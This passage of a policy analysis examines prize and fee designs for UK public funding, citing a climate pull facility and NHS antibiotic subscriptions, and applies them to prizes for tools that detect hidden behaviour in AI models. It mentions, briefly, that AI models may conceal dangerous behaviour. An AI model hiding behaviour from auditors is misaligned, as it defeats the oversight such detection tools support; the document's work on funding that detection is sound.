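The first notice came more than 29 months before the contract's planned start. Once the contract began, the manager would have to find and develop projects before any innovator could earn a payment. *Climate Innovation Pull Facility*, a listing by Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, marks the manager's contract as awarded but names no supplier.

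Some of the delay may come from the scheme's size and its work in several countries. Procurement law was also changing. In July 2024, DESNZ (2024) expected to use the new Procurement Act, but the Act's start date slipped. DESNZ (2025) opened the tender under an older procedure on 12 February 2025, 12 days before the Act came into force.

This pace would be too slow for an AI fund, because a prize condition written in December 2023 would have been badly out of date by June 2026. DBIST could shorten the process by running the first contest itself, or by setting the technical target only once the manager was appointed.

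The plans also show how easily a pull fund can become like an ordinary one. DESNZ's *Climate Innovation Pull Facility (CIPF)* (2025) sets the initial contract at £183 million, with at least £150 million for projects, and says that most of the project money will be grant funding. Those grants might still depend on results, because "grant" can describe a payment's legal form rather than its timing. But if the manager pays them upfront, DESNZ will keep much of the risk that pull funding is supposed to transfer.

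### An annual fee for antibiotics

Doctors try to save new antibiotics for infections that older drugs can't treat, because bacteria become resistant to drugs in wide use. A company paid per dose may therefore earn very little from a drug that is valuable to keep in reserve. The British solution is to pay a fixed annual fee for access, regardless of how many patients take the drug. Clancy and colleagues list this as an example of a procurement contract. In 2022 the NHS in England signed the first two agreements, with Pfizer and Shionogi, each worth up to £10 million a year for up to ten years.

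Both drugs already existed, so the two contracts could not have led to their invention. The contracts may encourage companies to develop other antibiotics, if the companies believe the NHS will offer similar terms again.

A tool for finding hidden behaviour in AI models has a similar problem. AISI might want to limit how often developers can use it, which would reduce the income of a company that charged for each check. An annual fee would pay the company to keep the tool working and available, however rarely auditors ran it.

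The fee could also depend on an annual retest with new models. A tool that passed in 2027 and failed in 2029 would stop earning money, whereas a prize-winner would already have received the full payment. AISI could pay £1 million a year for a 90% detection rate and £2 million for 95%, so a company that narrowly missed 95% would lose half the fee instead of all of it.

However, a fee is an expensive way to pay for the original research. If a start-up's investors want a 20% annual return, £2 million at the end of each of five years is worth £6.0 million to the start-up on the day it wins, but costs the government £9.2 million in today's money. The start-up also has to pay for updating the tool. A prize for the invention, followed by a smaller fee for upkeep, would probably be better value.

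### British suppliers or the best tool

The chip commitment began as a promise to British start-ups. By June 2026 the wording was more open, and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* described British firms as "well placed to compete". All three winners were British, and RCR Wireless's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) concluded that the government had favoured British firms in the contest without going as far as full protectionism.

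This is reasonable if the main aim is to build a British chip industry. It is harder to justify for a tool meant to reveal dangerous behaviour in AI models, because a weaker tool leaves the public less safe no matter where its maker is based.

Opening the contest to teams from abroad need not cost more. Suppose the four teams in the earlier example were the best in the world instead of the best in Britain, and each had a 40% chance of success instead of 25%, with the same costs. The chance of getting at least one working check would rise from 68% to 87%. Because each team would be more likely to win, the prize could fall from £10.1 million to £7.9 million, and the expected payout would still be £6.9 million.

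Another government might stop a foreign winner from supplying Britain, and AISI might not want to show secret test methods to a foreign firm. For most tools, DBIST could let anyone enter and require the winner to provide a working copy, its code and technical support in Britain. For the most sensitive work, it could invite only vetted teams.

The Subsidy Control Act also generally prohibits subsidies that depend on using British goods or services instead of imported ones, so DBIST could not easily require every entrant to run its tool on British chips. DESNZ said the tender for its climate fund was covered by an international procurement agreement, under which governments open many of their contracts to one another's suppliers. American law is stricter about who may win, since the 2010 act requires a company to be incorporated and have its main place of business in the United States.

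### Changing the target

A fixed target protects teams, but it can leave the government paying for something it no longer wants. In its July 2026 notice to organisations interested in hosting the new supercomputer, DSIT said it would adapt the system's requirements as needs and technology changed. It also made any later award subject to approval, budget availability and policy priorities. Those terms were fair for a notice that asked only for expressions of interest, but investors in a three-year research project would see them as a way for the government to get out of its promise to pay.

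The department can keep the right to cancel if it promises to refund what teams have spent. Without refunds, the four teams would need a prize of £19.7 million to accept a 20% chance of cancellation each year. That would fall to £12.8 million if DBIST agreed to refund each team's £1 million at the end of the year in which it cancelled. With refunds, DBIST would have a 49% chance of paying the teams a total of £4 million and getting nothing useful.

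DBIST would need to check the teams' accounts before refunding them, which adds some of the paperwork of a grant. It should also set a maximum refund in advance, so that a struggling team could not profit by spending heavily just before an expected cancellation.

Smaller changes could follow a fixed timetable. For example, the department could choose new test models each year but keep the same pass mark. If it wanted to raise the pass mark, it could give teams that had already registered another year to meet the old one.

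### Money waiting for a winner

Suppose DBIST divides £50 million into five prizes of £10 million, each with a 68% chance of being won. On average it will pay out £34 million. There is a 19% chance that it will pay no more than £20 million, leaving at least £30 million unused.

Reserving only £40 million would leave a 15% chance that all five teams succeed and the fund falls £10 million short. American law would not allow an agency to announce prizes on those terms. That restriction is sensible, since the teams most likely to lose out would be those that finished last, perhaps because they had attempted the hardest problem.

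Reserving £50 million costs the public little in interest until someone wins. If the money stays with the Treasury, the government doesn't have to borrow it until then. If a trust holds it in government bonds, the interest on the bonds roughly offsets the cost of borrowing. The main loss is that DBIST can't use that part of its budget for anything else. That money would pay for 250 research grants of the maximum size under AISI's Challenge Fund. A deadline limits this loss, and DBIST could agree with the Treasury in advance that unclaimed money would go to the next set of prizes.

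Ministers may also find it hard to wait. Clancy and colleagues point out that the work a prize encourages can be difficult to see before anyone wins, which makes the scheme hard to defend even when it is going well. The chip announcement included company names and a forecast of 450 jobs more than a year before the hardware was due to go live. After the same amount of time, a prize fund might have only a list of registered teams to show.

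Small yearly prizes for the best entries would let ministers see whether the tools were improving and give teams results to show investors. Paying large sums for early activity would be a mistake, because the fund would then need to choose teams and monitor their work, as it would with grants.

### The staff needed before launch

DBIST would need people to write the trigger, try out the test and negotiate the legal terms before it announced anything. The table gives a rough estimate for a £50 million fund with a year to prepare, based on judgement rather than figures from an existing scheme.

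| Role | Full-time staff | Main task before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programme director | 1 | Secure approval and take responsibility for decisions |
| AI evaluation engineers | 3 | Build a trial version of each test |
| Security and cryptography specialists | 2 | Look for ways to cheat |
| Statistician | 1 | Set pass marks and sample sizes |
| Economist | 1 | Estimate costs and choose the size of each prize |
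| Lawyer and procurement specialist | 2 | Write the rules and the contract with entrants |
| Finance and subsidy specialist | 1 | Agree the budget treatment and record the case for a subsidy |
| Manager for entrants and AI companies | 1 | Find likely teams and arrange access to models |

At £120,000 each a year including overheads, the 12 staff would cost £1.4 million. The department would probably also need outside advice. Stotles' *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support* lists a £498,300 contract under which Red Oak Consulting advised DSIT on buying computing services and planning its public supercomputers. A similar contract, plus £160,000 for a trial with 80 test models, would bring the cost before launch to about £2.1 million.

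Half the team might then stay for three years, costing £2.2 million. The full test for hidden behaviour, an attempt to defeat the leading tool and a second laboratory's check would add £1.9 million. This would bring the total to about £6.2 million, or £12 for every £100 of prize money, excluding tests for the other prizes. The climate fund could spend up to £33 million of its initial £183 million on things other than projects, or up to £22 for every £100 that reaches projects, but its manager also has to help develop them.

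The engineers may be harder to find than the money. AISI already employs people who can build these tests, but lending three of them to DBIST for a year would slow AISI's own work. Hiring engineers from AI companies could create conflicts of interest, especially if their former employers planned to compete for a prize. The department should therefore start with one or two prizes, so that the same small team can test the entries properly, and announce more only after the first contest shows that the rules work.
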